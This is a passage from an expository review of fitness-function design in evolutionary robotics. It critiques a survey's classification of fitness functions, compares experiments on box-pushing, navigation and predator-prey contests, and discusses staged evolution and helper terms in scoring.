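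Some simpler variants also worked. Marocco and Floreano scored a camera-equipped Koala on the sum of its wheel speeds minus their difference, which is twice the speed of the slower wheel when both go forward. The score is 0 for standing still and negative for spinning. Although the function has no proximity term, in 15 generations the robot learned to get around its arena. According to the survey, Ziegler and Banzhaf only minimised the difference between the wheel speeds. As printed, that formula gives a motionless robot the best possible score, so either the survey left something out or their controllers rarely stood still.

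Measuring distance instead of wheel speed changes a fitness function's class. Okura and colleagues kept a penalty for sensor activity but replaced speed with distance travelled, and the survey calls their function tailored. Hoffmann and Montealegre scored a LEGO robot only on the length of its path around a circuit, measured by an odometer on a trailing wheel, and the survey calls their function aggregate. They needed no term for walls, because a robot stuck against one travels no distance. However, path length also rewards driving in small circles.

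### Two meanings of "behavioural"

Floreano and Urzelai call distance covered "behavioural", while Nelson and colleagues call it "aggregate", because they define "behavioural" differently. A walking robot's controller sends signals to the legs, the legs and body move, and the robot gets somewhere. For Floreano and Urzelai, "behavioural" covers both the movement and the result, but not the signals. Nelson and colleagues use it for the signals and the movement, and class the result as "aggregate".

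| What the term measures | For Floreano and Urzelai | For Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm of the leg signals | functional | behavioural |
| Belly touching the floor | behavioural | behavioural |
| Distance covered | behavioural | aggregate |

The two vocabularies match only in the middle row, which makes the papers look more opposed than they are. Floreano and Urzelai recommend behavioural fitness, while Nelson and colleagues warn that what they call behavioural fitness mostly refines the designer's own strategy. Yet both would rather score distance than leg rhythm, because they distrust functions that prescribe how the robot moves. Below, "behavioural" has the survey's meaning.

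### Functions that fit more than one class

An aggregate function measures success at the task, so whether a function counts as aggregate depends on the wording of the task. Nelson and colleagues note this for several entries in their survey. Zufferey and colleagues, for example, evolved an indoor blimp using its speed as the fitness score. Nelson and colleagues call this function aggregate "when selecting for the task of movement" and add that it selects for wall avoidance only implicitly. But their table lists the task as locomotion with wall avoidance, and speed measures success at that task only indirectly.

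The survey puts three speed-based fitness functions for nearly the same task in different classes, ranging from "very low" to "high" prior knowledge. It classes the blimp's function as aggregate, Marocco and Floreano's for the Koala as tailored, and Ziegler and Banzhaf's for the Khepera as behavioural. There is a case for separating the blimp, because its function measures the speed of the whole body, and wheels can turn without moving a robot. That does not explain why the two wheeled robots are in different classes, since both functions use only wheel speeds and both groups wanted robots that moved about without hitting things.

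Nelson and colleagues call a fitness function behavioural if the task is so simple that it is itself just a sensor-and-motor behaviour, but they do not always follow this rule. Nehmzow evolved robots to turn towards a light and scored them on the share of time they spent facing it. The survey lists this function as tailored, even though facing the light is the whole task and the survey elsewhere uses the same measurement as its example of a behavioural term.

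The survey also lists Floreano and Urzelai's light-switching score as tailored, although it rewards only the outcome. The survey acknowledges that the score put little knowledge into the robots, but doesn't explain why it isn't aggregate. The reason can't be that the score is graded or uses time, because the survey counts distance walked, which is graded, and the clock-based scores in the predator and prey contest as aggregate. The light-switching score probably belongs in that class too, which would lower its rating for designer knowledge from "moderate" to "very low".

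The shorter Khepera formula, V × (1 − i), is a problem for the ranking. In that experiment the robot had a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds and recharged on a black patch under a lamp in one corner. Floreano and Mondada gave no points for going to the patch, but the robots learned to return to it because a longer life gave them more time to earn points for driving. The survey classes the function as behavioural, which correctly describes its terms. But a rating of "high" prior knowledge suggests that the designer told the robots how to solve the task, when the function contains nothing about returning to a charger.

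At the other extreme, even a bare distance score may reflect a little of what the designer knows. Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved walking machines, including their bodies, and scored them on distance, but they started measuring only after each machine had settled on the ground, so that falling over did not count as travel. Nelson and colleagues say this makes the function "technically tailored, to a small degree", but leave it in the aggregate class.

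The classes are more reliable for single terms than for whole functions. People can usually agree that a term for wheel speed measures an action and a term for delivered pegs measures a result. They agree less often about a whole function, because they first have to agree on the task, which researchers often describe only loosely.

### Where the 53 works fall

Tailored functions account for 24 of the 53 works, or 45%. Tailored and behavioural functions together account for 34, nearly two-thirds, and Nelson and colleagues write that designers arrive at both kinds by trial and error. Reclassifying a few works would not change these shares much, though moving three or four from tailored to aggregate would make aggregate clearly the second-largest class.

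The ten behavioural entries date from 1996 to 2001, and the ten aggregate entries from 2000 to 2004. This fits the survey's remark that until recently the field had largely dismissed aggregate selection because of the bootstrap problem. But the aggregate entries cover an unusually narrow set of tasks, so they do not show that the field had solved the problem. Nine of the ten are about getting a robot to move at all, by walking, crawling, driving, flapping or floating, and the tenth is about pushing a ball. None involves approaching a light, or fetching something and carrying it back.

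At least nine of the ten score distance, height or speed, and none of those nine uses pass or fail. When the score is distance, a random controller that twitches forward by a centimetre beats one that does not move, whereas the foraging robot scores nothing until it delivers an object.

The survey also includes aggregate functions for harder tasks, but in other classes. Three of the four works in the environmental and competitive classes used an aggregate score, and each had some other means of getting evolution started. Nakamura scored a simulated robot only on how quickly it picked up a peg and dropped it outside the arena, and started it off already holding the peg. The predator and prey robots were scored only on outcomes, and each side began against an equally unskilled opponent. Nelson and Grant scored teams of robots on games won, drawn and lost, but switched to a tailored function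 whenever no controller in the population could win a game.

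## Does less built-in knowledge give better robots?

Nelson and colleagues use their ranking to argue that designers should put less knowledge into fitness functions. The argument has four steps:

1. The fitness function holds the most explicit part of the designer's knowledge of the solution.
2. The more of the solution the function specifies, the less of the evolved behaviour is new.
3. New behaviour is what matters, because the field wants robots for tasks that designers do not understand.
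4. The most advanced work is therefore the work that evolves the hardest tasks from the least knowledge.

*Competitive relative performance and fitness selection for evolutionary robotics* (2003) had already called fitness selection the main factor holding the field back.

"Better" in this argument means that the robot learned more for itself, and such a robot can still drive worse than one whose designer told it what to do. Most experiments that compare fitness functions measure how well the robots perform, so they mainly show how leaving out knowledge affects performance. Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, remark that few publications study the effect of different fitness functions.

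### Four scores for pushing a box

Nelson and colleagues draw support from a comparison by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper, Kortmann and Postma, published in 2000. The task was for a Khepera to push a box. The group evolved separate populations of 30 neural networks with four fitness functions, and each function led to a solution within 250 generations. In words, the functions were:

| Function | What raises the score | What lowers it |
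|---|---|---|
| 1 | total distance the box moved | half the final distance between box and robot |
| 2 | distance the box moved in each time step | half the change in the distance between box and robot |
| 3 | activity of the two front proximity sensors | activity of four light sensors |
| 4 | activity of the two front proximity sensors, wheel speed | difference between the wheel speeds |

The first function gave the best robots, and the group demonstrated only those on a real Khepera. Nelson and colleagues point out that this function also contained the least knowledge of the task. They suggest that the group's ideas about what a good solution looks like may not have helped.

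The fourth function shows how such ideas can go wrong. A robot that presses against a wall with its wheels slipping gets the maximum score without touching the box, because its front sensors are active and its wheels are turning fast at the same speed. The first function gives it a score below zero, because the box has not moved and the robot is some distance from it.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the first two functions contain the same knowledge. If the box moves 2, 3 and 1 cm in three steps, the steps add up to the total of 6 cm, and the changes in the robot's distance add up in the same way. For robots that start equally far from the box, the two functions should then rank every controller identically. They differ only if the first measures the straight line from the box's start to its finish while the second counts every small movement, in which case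 the second also rewards pushing the box back and forth. Either way, the first function's lead over the second is not evidence about the effect of designer knowledge. The useful comparison is between the two functions that measure the box and the two that measure the robot's sensors and wheels.

Nelson and colleagues also give no scores and do not say how the group judged the robots. They describe the task as pushing the box towards a light, but only the third function involves light. If the group judged the robots by how far the box moved, the first function had an advantage, because its robots evolved on that measure.

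Measuring the box also has a practical drawback. It makes the winning function external, in Floreano and Urzelai's terms, so a laboratory that evolved the robots on hardware would have to track the box.

### Three functions on one real robot

Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009), in *Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles*, ran the comparison entirely on hardware. Doitsidis is also one of the survey's three authors. Their wheeled robot, HELOT, had a sonar in front, an infrared sensor on each side, wheel counters and a compass. It had to drive to a target in a 3.7 by 4.5 m arena with fixed obstacles.

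Its controller used fuzzy logic, which works with rules such as "if an obstacle is close on the left and the target is straight ahead, then set these wheel speeds". Words like "close" have no sharp boundary, so a curve called a membership function defines the degree to which a sensor reading counts as close. A human expert wrote the rules, and evolution adjusted only the curves.

The group evolved controllers for 80 generations with each of three functions, and kept everything else the same:

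- **Behavioural:** average wheel speed, multiplied by the sum of three sensor values that are highest when nothing is near. The target does not appear in it.
- **Aggregate:** an exponential function of how much closer to the target the robot finished than it began.
- **Tailored:** the aggregate score plus the three sensor values.

(As printed, the aggregate score goes up when the robot finishes further away, so the subtraction in it is probably the wrong way round.)

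Each controller had 30 seconds per trial. The best ones then had a minute to get as close as possible to a target in each of four tests. Doitsidis and colleagues compared them by adding up four ratios, one each for closeness to the target, time taken, clearance from obstacles and speed. On each measure, the best of the three robots earned 1, so the maximum total was 4.

| Test | Behavioural | Tailored | Aggregate |
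|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.567 | 4.000 | 3.732 |
| 2 | 3.583 | 3.700 | 3.715 |
| 3 | 3.816 | 3.681 | 3.837 |
| 4 | 3.771 | 3.778 | 3.859 |
| Mean | 3.684 | 3.790 | 3.786 |

Doitsidis and colleagues conclude that the tailored function suits this kind of navigation best. However, its lead over the aggregate function is only 0.004 out of 4, and the aggregate function won three of the four tests. Each test used only one controller per function, so a gap that small is not evidence that either function is better.

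The behavioural function's last place is also uncertain. According to the measurements for test 4, its robot came closest to the target and did so soonest. The group's formula gives a score of 3.98 for those measurements, the best in that test, but the table lists 3.77. The other two scores for test 4 follow from their measurements, so one of the behavioural entries must be a mistake. If the correct score is 3.98, the behavioural mean rises to 3.74, which is still the lowest but halves the gap. The paper also prints identical measurements for tests 2 and 3, although the scores differ.

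In test 1, the three robots came within 64, 65 and 48 mm of the target, so all of them essentially reached it. The behavioural robot did so even though its fitness function would have given just as high a score to a robot that drove quickly in any open direction. It found the target because one of its controller's inputs was the angle between its heading and the direction of the target, and the expert's rules already turned that angle into wheel speeds. This is an exception to the claim that the fitness function holds the most explicit knowledge of the solution, because on HELOT the rules held more and evolution could only fine-tune them.

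The experiment also had no strictly aggregate function. A score for closeness rewards partial success, and the survey classes similar scores as tailored. With all three functions, Doitsidis and colleagues also penalised any robot whose sensors detected obstacles too close for too much of the trial, to weed out robots that got stuck. Their remark that efficient controllers can come from "only measuring success or failure" therefore goes beyond what they tested.

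One result does support the idea that a less prescriptive function leaves room for new behaviour. In test 2, the robot evolved with the aggregate function took a completely different route from the other two and came within 42 mm of the target, against 43 mm for the robot evolved with the tailored function. But this is one route in one test, and the same expert's rules produced all three.

### When more knowledge makes the task easier

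Divband Soorati and Hamann studied four of the survey's seven classes. They evolved neural networks in simulation with NEAT, which evolves a network's structure as well as its connection strengths. The tasks included obstacle avoidance and periodic goal homing, in which a robot has to keep returning to a particular place.

A robot that scores 0.8 under one fitness function is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 under another, so Divband Soorati and Hamann tested the best controllers again after evolution. They looked at how quickly each run converged and how well the controllers could adapt, and compared the results across the classes.

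They found that more built-in knowledge can make a task simpler to evolve, and they urge researchers to consider a function's class when comparing studies. Nelson and colleagues would not dispute this, since they expect evolution to have trouble getting started with sparse functions, but they would consider success on an easier task a smaller achievement. Still, the finding is evidence against generalizing from the box-pushing result that designers' knowledge is useless.

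### The engineer's answer

Someone who needs a robot to cross a hallway wants it to arrive every time and usually does not care whether the method is new. From that point of view, the standard in steps 3 and 4 of the argument is the wrong one for judging the field. The designers fully understood nearly all the tasks in the survey.

Nolfi's 1997 Khepera robot had to find a peg, grip it, carry it to the edge of the arena and drop it outside. Nolfi split the task into parts, coded one by hand and evolved the rest, using a fitness function so detailed that, according to Nelson and colleagues, it allowed only one overall solution. He ran evolution ten times, with 100 controllers and 1,000 generations each, and got controllers that succeeded in over 90% of attempts, in simulation and on the real robot. Nelson and colleagues count this among the most complex behaviours the field had evolved. They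 contrast it with three others, which Floreano and Urzelai, Capi and Doya, and Nelson and Grant evolved using functions with relatively little built-in knowledge. So complex behaviour can evolve with or without a detailed function.

Engineers also care about training time and the risk of damage. Ebner and Zell evolved obstacle avoidance in a hallway on a service robot over a metre tall. Fifty generations of 75 controllers took about 200 hours. Nelson and colleagues do not consider halving computing time a real advance, but on this robot it would save about four days of driving. Robots of that size can also damage walls and equipment, so unexpected solutions are less welcome.

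A designer can sometimes compute the right answer. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) describes a fitness function for robots whose bodies evolve along with their behaviour. The function uses A*, a standard path-planning algorithm, to find a route across a map of the obstacles, then compares the robot's behaviour with that route. By the survey's standard, this is an extreme amount of built-in knowledge. The function also limits robots to 15 parts, because otherwise evolution could produce a robot long enough to reach the goal without moving, and a score based only on reaching the goal would reward it.

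The engineers' most familiar objection to purely aggregate scores is the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues accept it and propose starting with a tailored function until the robots can do the task at least badly, then scoring only success or failure. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* instead proposes keeping the extra goals separate from the main one and using them to guide the early generations. Both remedies add knowledge at the start, when it helps most, and try to keep it from determining the final result.

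### Comparisons between laboratories

Few researchers tested several fitness functions on the same task, and comparing results from different laboratories can mislead. The table shows five of the survey's experiments on moving around without hitting things.

| Experiment | Class | Robot | Controller | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marocco and Floreano | tailored | Koala with camera | neural network | 15 |
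| Okura and colleagues | tailored | Khepera | evolvable hardware | about 20 |
| Matellán and colleagues | behavioural | Khepera | fuzzy rules | 60 |
| Ziegler and Banzhaf | behavioural | Khepera, evolved in simulation | directed graph | 160 |
| Jakobi | behavioural | eight-legged robot, evolved in simulation | neural network | 3,500 |

These numbers are only weak evidence that more designer knowledge makes evolution slower, and Divband Soorati and Hamann found the opposite when they varied the function themselves. Jakobi's robot had eight legs to coordinate, and no two of the five experiments used the same robot with the same kind of controller. The amount of work in a generation also varied. Marocco and Floreano tested 40 controllers in each one, while Nordin and colleagues used a population of 10,000 for the same task.

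The same problem affects the survey's comparison of walking robots. Gomi and Ide's four-factor score and other groups' simple distance scores both produced working gaits, so the more complex score wasn't necessary for walking in general. But the comparison doesn't show which score would have done better on Gomi and Ide's robot.

Nelson and colleagues call their comparisons qualitative and expect the field to eventually need formal measures of task difficulty. Without such measures, researchers can rank two experiments by "harder tasks from less knowledge" only when one clearly solves a harder task with no more built-in knowledge, or clearly uses less knowledge on a task at least as hard.

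### The experiments nobody published

Nelson and colleagues admit that most failed attempts have probably never appeared in print, and this limits what the published successes can prove.

Suppose 20 laboratories try an aggregate score and 5 get a working robot, while 20 others try a behavioural score and 18 succeed. If laboratories publish only the successes, a reader finds 5 papers on the first method and 18 on the second, all reporting that the method works, and cannot tell how often either one failed. Likewise, the survey's ten aggregate entries could come from 11 attempts or from 100.

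The gap probably inflates the apparent success of sparse functions more than that of detailed ones. When evolution fails to start with an aggregate score, every controller scores zero and there is little to write about. When a behavioural score fails, the designer can usually see what went wrong, such as a robot spinning on the spot, and add a term to prevent it. A published formula may therefore be the last of several versions. This also makes it hard to tell how much knowledge a task needs, because a success with a detailed function shows only that its built-in knowledge was enough. We can't tell whether a simpler version would have worked unless the laboratory tried one and reported it.

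Despite this bias, a single success can show that something is possible, such as a robot learning to walk from a distance score. Judging reliability also requires the number of runs that failed, which some groups did report. Nordin and colleagues repeated their simulated obstacle-avoidance experiment 100 times from different starting populations, and 82 runs produced useful controllers. Quinn and colleagues evolved three robots to move in formation, and all 100 of their separate runs eventually produced a capable controller. Both groups used functions with a good deal of designer knowledge in them, so neither figure indicates how often a sparse score would have worked.

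## Evolving in stages: changing the task, the surroundings or the opponent

Designers usually address the bootstrap problem by evolving robots in stages. They can change the fitness function from stage to stage, which Nelson and colleagues call functional incremental evolution. They can also keep the function the same and make the surroundings harder, which is environmental incremental evolution. A few researchers have instead changed the robot's body or matched evolving robots against opponents that improve alongside them.

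### Three scores for a robot that steers by sight

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, describe an early staged experiment on a physical robot at the University of Sussex. The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across that hung from a frame above the arena. Motors moved it along the frame as if it were driving on two wheels. A camera inside it looked down onto a tilted mirror, which turned to face the robot's direction of travel. The control network received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the camera image, and the size and position of the patches evolved along with the network's wiring.

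The arena was dark and the targets were white paper. Each controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, which started in different directions, and only its worst score counted, so a controller could not do well by happening to face the target. The program recorded the robot's position 20 times in each trial. The targets and the score changed together:

| Stage | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white paper 150 cm wide along one wall | sum of the 20 distances from the opposite wall |
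| 2 | white paper 22 cm wide on the same wall | minus the sum of the 20 distances from the target |
| 3 | a triangle and a rectangle, side by side | progress towards the triangle, tripled close to it, minus a penalty close to the rectangle |

The 12th generation of stage one became the starting population for stage two, which produced a good controller within six generations. Stage three took about 15 more. With 30 controllers and an hour and a half per generation, the sequence took roughly 50 hours. (Nelson and colleagues give 20 generations for each function, but in the original paper 20 is the number of position readings in a trial.)

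The best controller from stage two turned on the spot until the target appeared in one of its patches, then drove straight ahead for as long as the target stayed there. It also worked from random starting points and with smaller targets of other shapes, and it followed a white cylinder that the group pushed around the arena. The best controller from stage three distinguished the triangle from the rectangle using only two patches. It drove forward when one patch was bright and the other dark. Near the rectangle, both patches became bright and it turned away. Near the triangle, the same turn quickly darkened one patch again, so the robot kept going almost straight.

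To check whether the first stage had helped, Harvey and colleagues ran evolution on the stage-two score alone, from the same initial population. Good controllers appeared after 15 generations, compared with 18 for the staged run, so the easier first stage saved no time. However, the controllers from the direct run did much worse than the staged ones when the group moved the target or changed its shape. Harvey and colleagues call this result suggestive and say they had too little data for a statistical test.

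The population that passed from stage one to stage two needed to be varied, because the best controller from stage one did very poorly on the new task. Nelson and colleagues write that each new population descended from the previous stage's best member. If the group had done that, it would have started stage two from one of its worse candidates for the new task.

Even the easy first stage ran into the bootstrap problem. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations, because noise swamped the differences between random controllers' scores. The group then watched all 30 random controllers and looked for interesting behaviour. They chose one that moved forward and changed its movement when the white paper came into view, and they filled the population with copies of it. Two runs from these copies each produced very good controllers in under ten generations. So a person's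 judgement did the work of an extra stage before stage one, and no formula recorded it. (The group later found that a software error had switched off the touch sensors, which made the first stage harder than they had intended.)

### Walking first, steering later

Legged robots suit staged evolution because each leg has to swing before the legs can be coordinated. Lewis, Fagg and Solidum first evolved the small networks that made each leg of their six-legged robot oscillate. They then evolved the connections between these networks until the robot walked.

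Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer, in *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance*, continued from walking to steering, also with six legs. They evolved programs that grew a neural network, and used a grammar to keep the networks from becoming too complicated. Nelson and colleagues reconstruct the two scores from the group's description:

F1 = c1 × d + c2 × L

F2 = distance covered before hitting an obstacle

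Here d is the greatest distance the robot reached, L measures how active its leg motors were, and c1 and c2 are weights. L gives evolution something to select before any robot can walk, because a robot that waves its legs without moving forward can outscore one that stands still. F2 has no such term, so both robots would have scored zero if the group had used it from the start. By the second stage every robot could already walk, so F2 could reward those that walked furthest without a collision. The group evolved a second network on top of the walking network to do the steering. They evolved both networks in simulation, and *Incremental evolution of neural controllers for navigation in a 6-legged robot* reports that the finished controllers also worked on the real robot.

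*Evolution and Development of Modular Control Architectures for 1-D Locomotion* used the same approach for simulated six-legged animals. It evolved a controller for walking straight ahead, then a second module that switched walking on and off in response to an outside signal.

Lee, Hallam and Lund split a task into parts that do not build on each other. According to Nelson and colleagues, Lee's group evolved one controller to push a box in a straight line and another to drive around the box. The group then evolved a third to decide when to use each of the other two, and scored it only on how far the box was from a light. They tested only the two basic skills on a real Khepera robot, so it is unclear how well the combined controller would have worked outside the simulator.

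Pasemann and colleagues added a sense between stages. For the first 100 generations, their Khepera controllers had no connections from the light sensors, and the score rewarded fast, straight driving. The group then connected the light sensors and ran another 100 generations with a score based only on light readings. They also added obstacles and removed lights during evolution. The second score had no term for avoiding walls, yet the best robots still found a light behind walls, even when they had to turn back and sometimes explore dead ends. Wall avoidance probably survived because a robot stuck against a wall could not reach the light.

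### The same score from easier starting points

Nakamura, Ishiguro and Uchikawa kept one fitness function throughout and changed only where the robot started. Their simulated robot had to find a peg, pick it up, carry it to the edge of the arena and drop it outside. Its score was:

F = t_max − t_finish

This is the time left over when the robot completes the task, and it rewards nothing else. Nelson and colleagues describe three stages:

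| Stage | Starting position | New skill | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | already holding the peg | carrying it to the edge and dropping it | 100 |
| 2 | peg directly in front of the gripper | picking it up | 400 |
| 3 | random position in the arena | finding it | 100 |

The robots learn the task backwards, so each new skill leads into a situation they can already handle. Suppose, for illustration, that a random controller has a one in ten chance of managing each of the four steps (finding, gripping, carrying and dropping), and that each generation has 100 controllers. From a random starting position, one controller in 10,000 would complete the task, or about one every 100 generations. If the peg starts in the gripper, only carrying and dropping remain, so one controller in 100 would succeed, and the first generation would probably contain one worth copying.

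Nolfi's detailed 1997 function, by contrast, enforced the whole sequence of steps on almost the same task, and his controllers worked reliably on a real robot. Nakamura's group evolved controllers that could do the whole task, but only in simulation, and the survey gives no success rate for them. A score based only on time can therefore produce the same sequence of actions, but the comparison doesn't show that it does so as reliably.

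Nakamura's group also specified how the robots should do the task. Someone who starts a robot with the peg in its gripper has already decided that it should grip and carry pegs. The group's three starting positions reverse the sequence that Nolfi's function enforced.

Miglino and colleagues changed the obstacles between the robot and its goal. For 200 generations the arena contained one simple wall. For the next 200 it contained a cul-de-sac, so the robot had to move away from the goal before it could get closer. The score was the same in both arenas and rewarded either closeness to the goal or good driving, but never both at the same moment. Good driving was measured with essentially the Khepera corridor formula. Changing the environment in stages can therefore be combined with a score that contains a lot of designer knowledge.

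The group compared networks with internal feedback, which can remember recent events, to networks that react only to current sensor readings. Both kinds learned the detour, but the networks with feedback reached the goal faster. The survey mentions no run that began in the cul-de-sac, so the value of the easier arena is unknown.

A designer can also offer the easy and hard surroundings at once. Trianni and Dorigo evolved groups of physically connected robots that had to travel together without falling into holes. A group scored nothing in a trial if any member fell in. Each group's score combined trials in three arenas, two of which had no holes, so early groups could earn points just by learning to move in a coordinated way. Nelson and colleagues regard this as partly a form of environmental staging, although nothing changed during the run. It also spares the designer from deciding when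 to move to the next stage. (Groups that train simulated walking robots with deep reinforcement learning usually do change the surroundings, by moving the robots to rougher terrain as they improve.)

### Changing the body

Josh Bongard changed the robot itself in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (2011). In some of his simulated populations, early generations of robots started life with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as they moved. Later generations gradually lost the legless phase, until the robots had legs from the start. These populations evolved gaits for the legged body sooner than populations that had legs throughout, and their gaits were more robust.

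One likely reason is that a robot lying on the ground cannot fall over, so even a poor controller can make some progress. Early generations could evolve coordinated movement before they had to balance. This approach is much easier in simulation than with physical robots, which would need legs that can grow.

### Opponents that improve

Competition between evolving robots can make a task harder without a planned schedule, because each robot's opponents can improve too. However, Nelson and colleagues note that in the most common arrangement for pursuit experiments, only one robot evolves. The other runs a fixed, hand-written controller, so it is part of the surroundings.

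In Nolfi and Floreano's contest between a predator and a prey robot, both sides evolved. If t is the moment of contact and t_max the length of the trial, their scores were:

F_prey = t / t_max

F_predator = 1 − t / t_max

If the predator catches the prey two-fifths of the way through the trial, the prey scores 0.4 and the predator 0.6. The scores always add up to 1, so one side can gain only at the other's expense. Scores this simple distinguish only weakly between controllers, so Nolfi and Floreano averaged each robot's results over several sets of trials before selecting parents.

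They hoped for an arms race, in which predators and prey would force each other to improve. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Each side had 100 controllers and evolved for 100 generations. Both became competent after about 25 generations, but then their performance rose and fell in turn instead of continuing to improve.

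Cycles like this can arise because each side has to beat only its current opponents. Suppose most prey escape by turning left. Predators that cut them off there spread through the population, which favors prey that turn right. Predators then adapt to right turns and lose the ability to deal with left turns, so turning left works again. Both sides keep changing, but neither gets better overall. Nolfi and Floreano reduced the cycling, but did not eliminate it, with a "hall of fame", in which robots also compete against champions from earlier generations. A predator that can no longer deal with left turns then loses points.

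Competition also makes scores hard to interpret. A predator that scores 0.6 in generation 25 and another that scores 0.6 in generation 100 may differ greatly in skill, because they faced different prey. Designers need a fixed test to tell whether the robots have improved.

Nelson and Grant (2006) used such a test. They evolved controllers for teams of small wheeled robots with colour cameras in a maze. Each team tried to find the other team's marker before its own was found. Every generation, the 40 controllers in the population played a tournament against each other, with every robot on a team running a copy of the same controller. The score was:

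F = 1.5 × wins − 0.5 × draws − losses

The weights favour teams that take risks. Over ten games, a controller that wins five and loses five scores 2.5, while one that draws every game scores −5. Two teams that wander about without finding anything and end in a draw therefore both lose points.

In an early population, every game may end in a draw. When no controller won a game, the program switched to a score that rewarded the greatest distance the robots travelled and subtracted penalties if the whole team got stuck or the controller sent commands the motors could not carry out. As soon as any controller won a game, the program went back to scoring the whole population on the tournament. Harvey's group had to choose when to change scores, whereas this rule made the change automatically and could reverse it if the population got worse.

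However, the rule is sensitive to luck, because one accidental win by one controller was enough to end the distance score for all 40. In that generation, the tournament would reward the lucky team and give the same score to every team that had drawn all its games, including those that had become good at exploring the maze.

After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-written controllers for the same game. Nelson and colleagues also cite programs outside robotics that learned checkers and Go from competition within a population as evidence that scoring only wins and losses can produce very capable players. But only one player can win those games. A robot that has to cross an empty room has no natural opponent, and a designer who invents a contest for it has to decide what the contest should reward.

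### Does staging only move the designer's knowledge?

The main objection to functional stages is that the designer has to supply more knowledge. An ordinary tailored function requires the designer to know some features of a good solution, while functional stages also require knowing the order in which a robot can learn them. Nelson and colleagues warn that for a difficult task, nobody can guarantee that the designer will be able to work out this order.

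They rate environmental stages as using less built-in knowledge, because a harder environment need not push evolution towards one particular solution. For example, a robot must get past a wall to reach a light behind it, but it may go left or right, or back away first. A fitness term for turning when the front sensors detect something rewards only that response, even where reversing would work better.

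This reply is convincing for obstacles but less so for starting positions, as Nakamura's peg task shows. Nelson and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much the choice of environments shaped the controllers in that experiment.

What remains fixed after a stage may matter more than whether the stage changes the score or the surroundings. Filliat's term for leg activity disappeared after the first stage, as did Nakamura's easy starting positions, so neither could raise a robot's score in the final stage. But Filliat's group built the steering network on top of a walking network they had already evolved. If the gait that covers the most ground is bad at turning, the steering network has to work with that gait anyway. Harvey's group let evolution keep changing the whole controller, so later stages could undo what had evolved in earlier ones.

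Researchers also disagree about whether narrowing the search is a fault. Nelson and colleagues worry that stages restrict evolution too much to produce anything new. Harvey and colleagues deliberately keep their populations genetically similar. They argue that crossing two unrelated controllers, even two good ones, almost always produces a useless one, and that evolution does better when it explores small changes around a population that already works. On that view, an earlier stage is useful because it restricts the search to a promising region. The drawback is that evolution will probably never find a solution far from that region.

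Direct tests of staging are rare. Nelson and Grant also compared gradually harder environments with a single environment and, according to the survey, found no clear advantage for either. Their comparison, like the one in Sussex, was too small for firm conclusions. In both, evolution could get started without an easier first stage, because Harvey's group began with a controller chosen by eye and Nelson and Grant had their fallback score. A more useful test would take a task on which unstaged evolution usually fails, run it perhaps 20 times with stages and 20 times without, and report how many runs of each kind produced a working robot.

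## Terms that change the goal and terms that only help the search

Some fitness terms only help the search. Filliat's group, for example, rewarded leg activity only until their robots could walk. Other terms remain permanently because they describe something the designer wants, such as a gait that doesn't waste power. *Beyond black-box optimization* (2014), a review by Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, bases its classification of selective pressures on this difference. Selective pressures are everything in an experiment that affects which robots reproduce.

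### Goal refiners and process helpers

According to Doncieux (2014), in *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. A goal refiner adds a requirement that changes which solution counts as best. A process helper is meant to make the search more efficient without changing the best solution. Either kind is task-specific if it uses knowledge about how to solve the task, and task-agnostic if it doesn't.

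| | Task-specific | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal refiner** | accuracy in following a path, added to speed, for a four-wheeled robot on slippery ground | transferability, or how well a controller's simulated behaviour carries over to the real robot |
| **Process helper** | points for passing waypoints around a circuit, to encourage full laps | behavioural diversity, or how differently a robot behaves from the rest of the population |

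The task-specific examples come from the literature that Vito Trianni and Manuel López-Ibáñez survey in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015). Doncieux's group worked on both task-agnostic examples. To estimate transferability, the group tested about a dozen controllers on the real robot during evolution and used the results to predict where the simulator could be trusted.

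Some parts of an experiment refine the goal even though they aren't listed as terms in the fitness function. The 2015 review *Evolutionary Robotics* gives the example of noise added to a simulator. The noise is meant to help controllers cross the reality gap between simulation and real robots, but it also rules out any controller that would score higher and is slightly less robust. Evolving on a physical robot can have a similar effect, because conditions such as the light in the room affect the scores.

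Whether a term counts as a process helper depends on what the designer intended, and a helper can accidentally change which solution is best. Doncieux and Mouret still call such a term a helper as long as nobody has clearly identified the change. This is a reasonable way to sort the literature, but a designer can't use it to check whether a particular term leaves the best solution unchanged.

### Adding a helper to the sum

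The usual way to add a helper is to give it a weight and add it to the score. Suppose a legged robot should walk as far as possible, and the designer adds leg activity, measured from 0 to 1, to help evolution get started:

F = distance in metres + w × leg activity

| Robot | Distance | Leg activity | F with w = 1 | F with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks steadily | 2.0 m | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Shakes its legs almost on the spot | 0.2 m | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

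With a weight of 4, the shaking robot wins and the helper has changed the goal. The order flips at a weight of 3.

Smaller weights also move the best solution, though less visibly. Let x be the robot's step rate, scaled so that the robot covers the most ground at x = 1. Suppose the distance in metres is 2 − (x − 1)² and the leg activity is 0.3x. If activity has weight w, the weighted sum is highest at x = 1 + 0.15w, which is above 1 for any positive w. This happens because stepping slightly faster than x = 1 barely reduces the distance but still raises the activity score. The robot loses about 2 cm of distance with a weight of 1 and 36 cm with a weight of 4.

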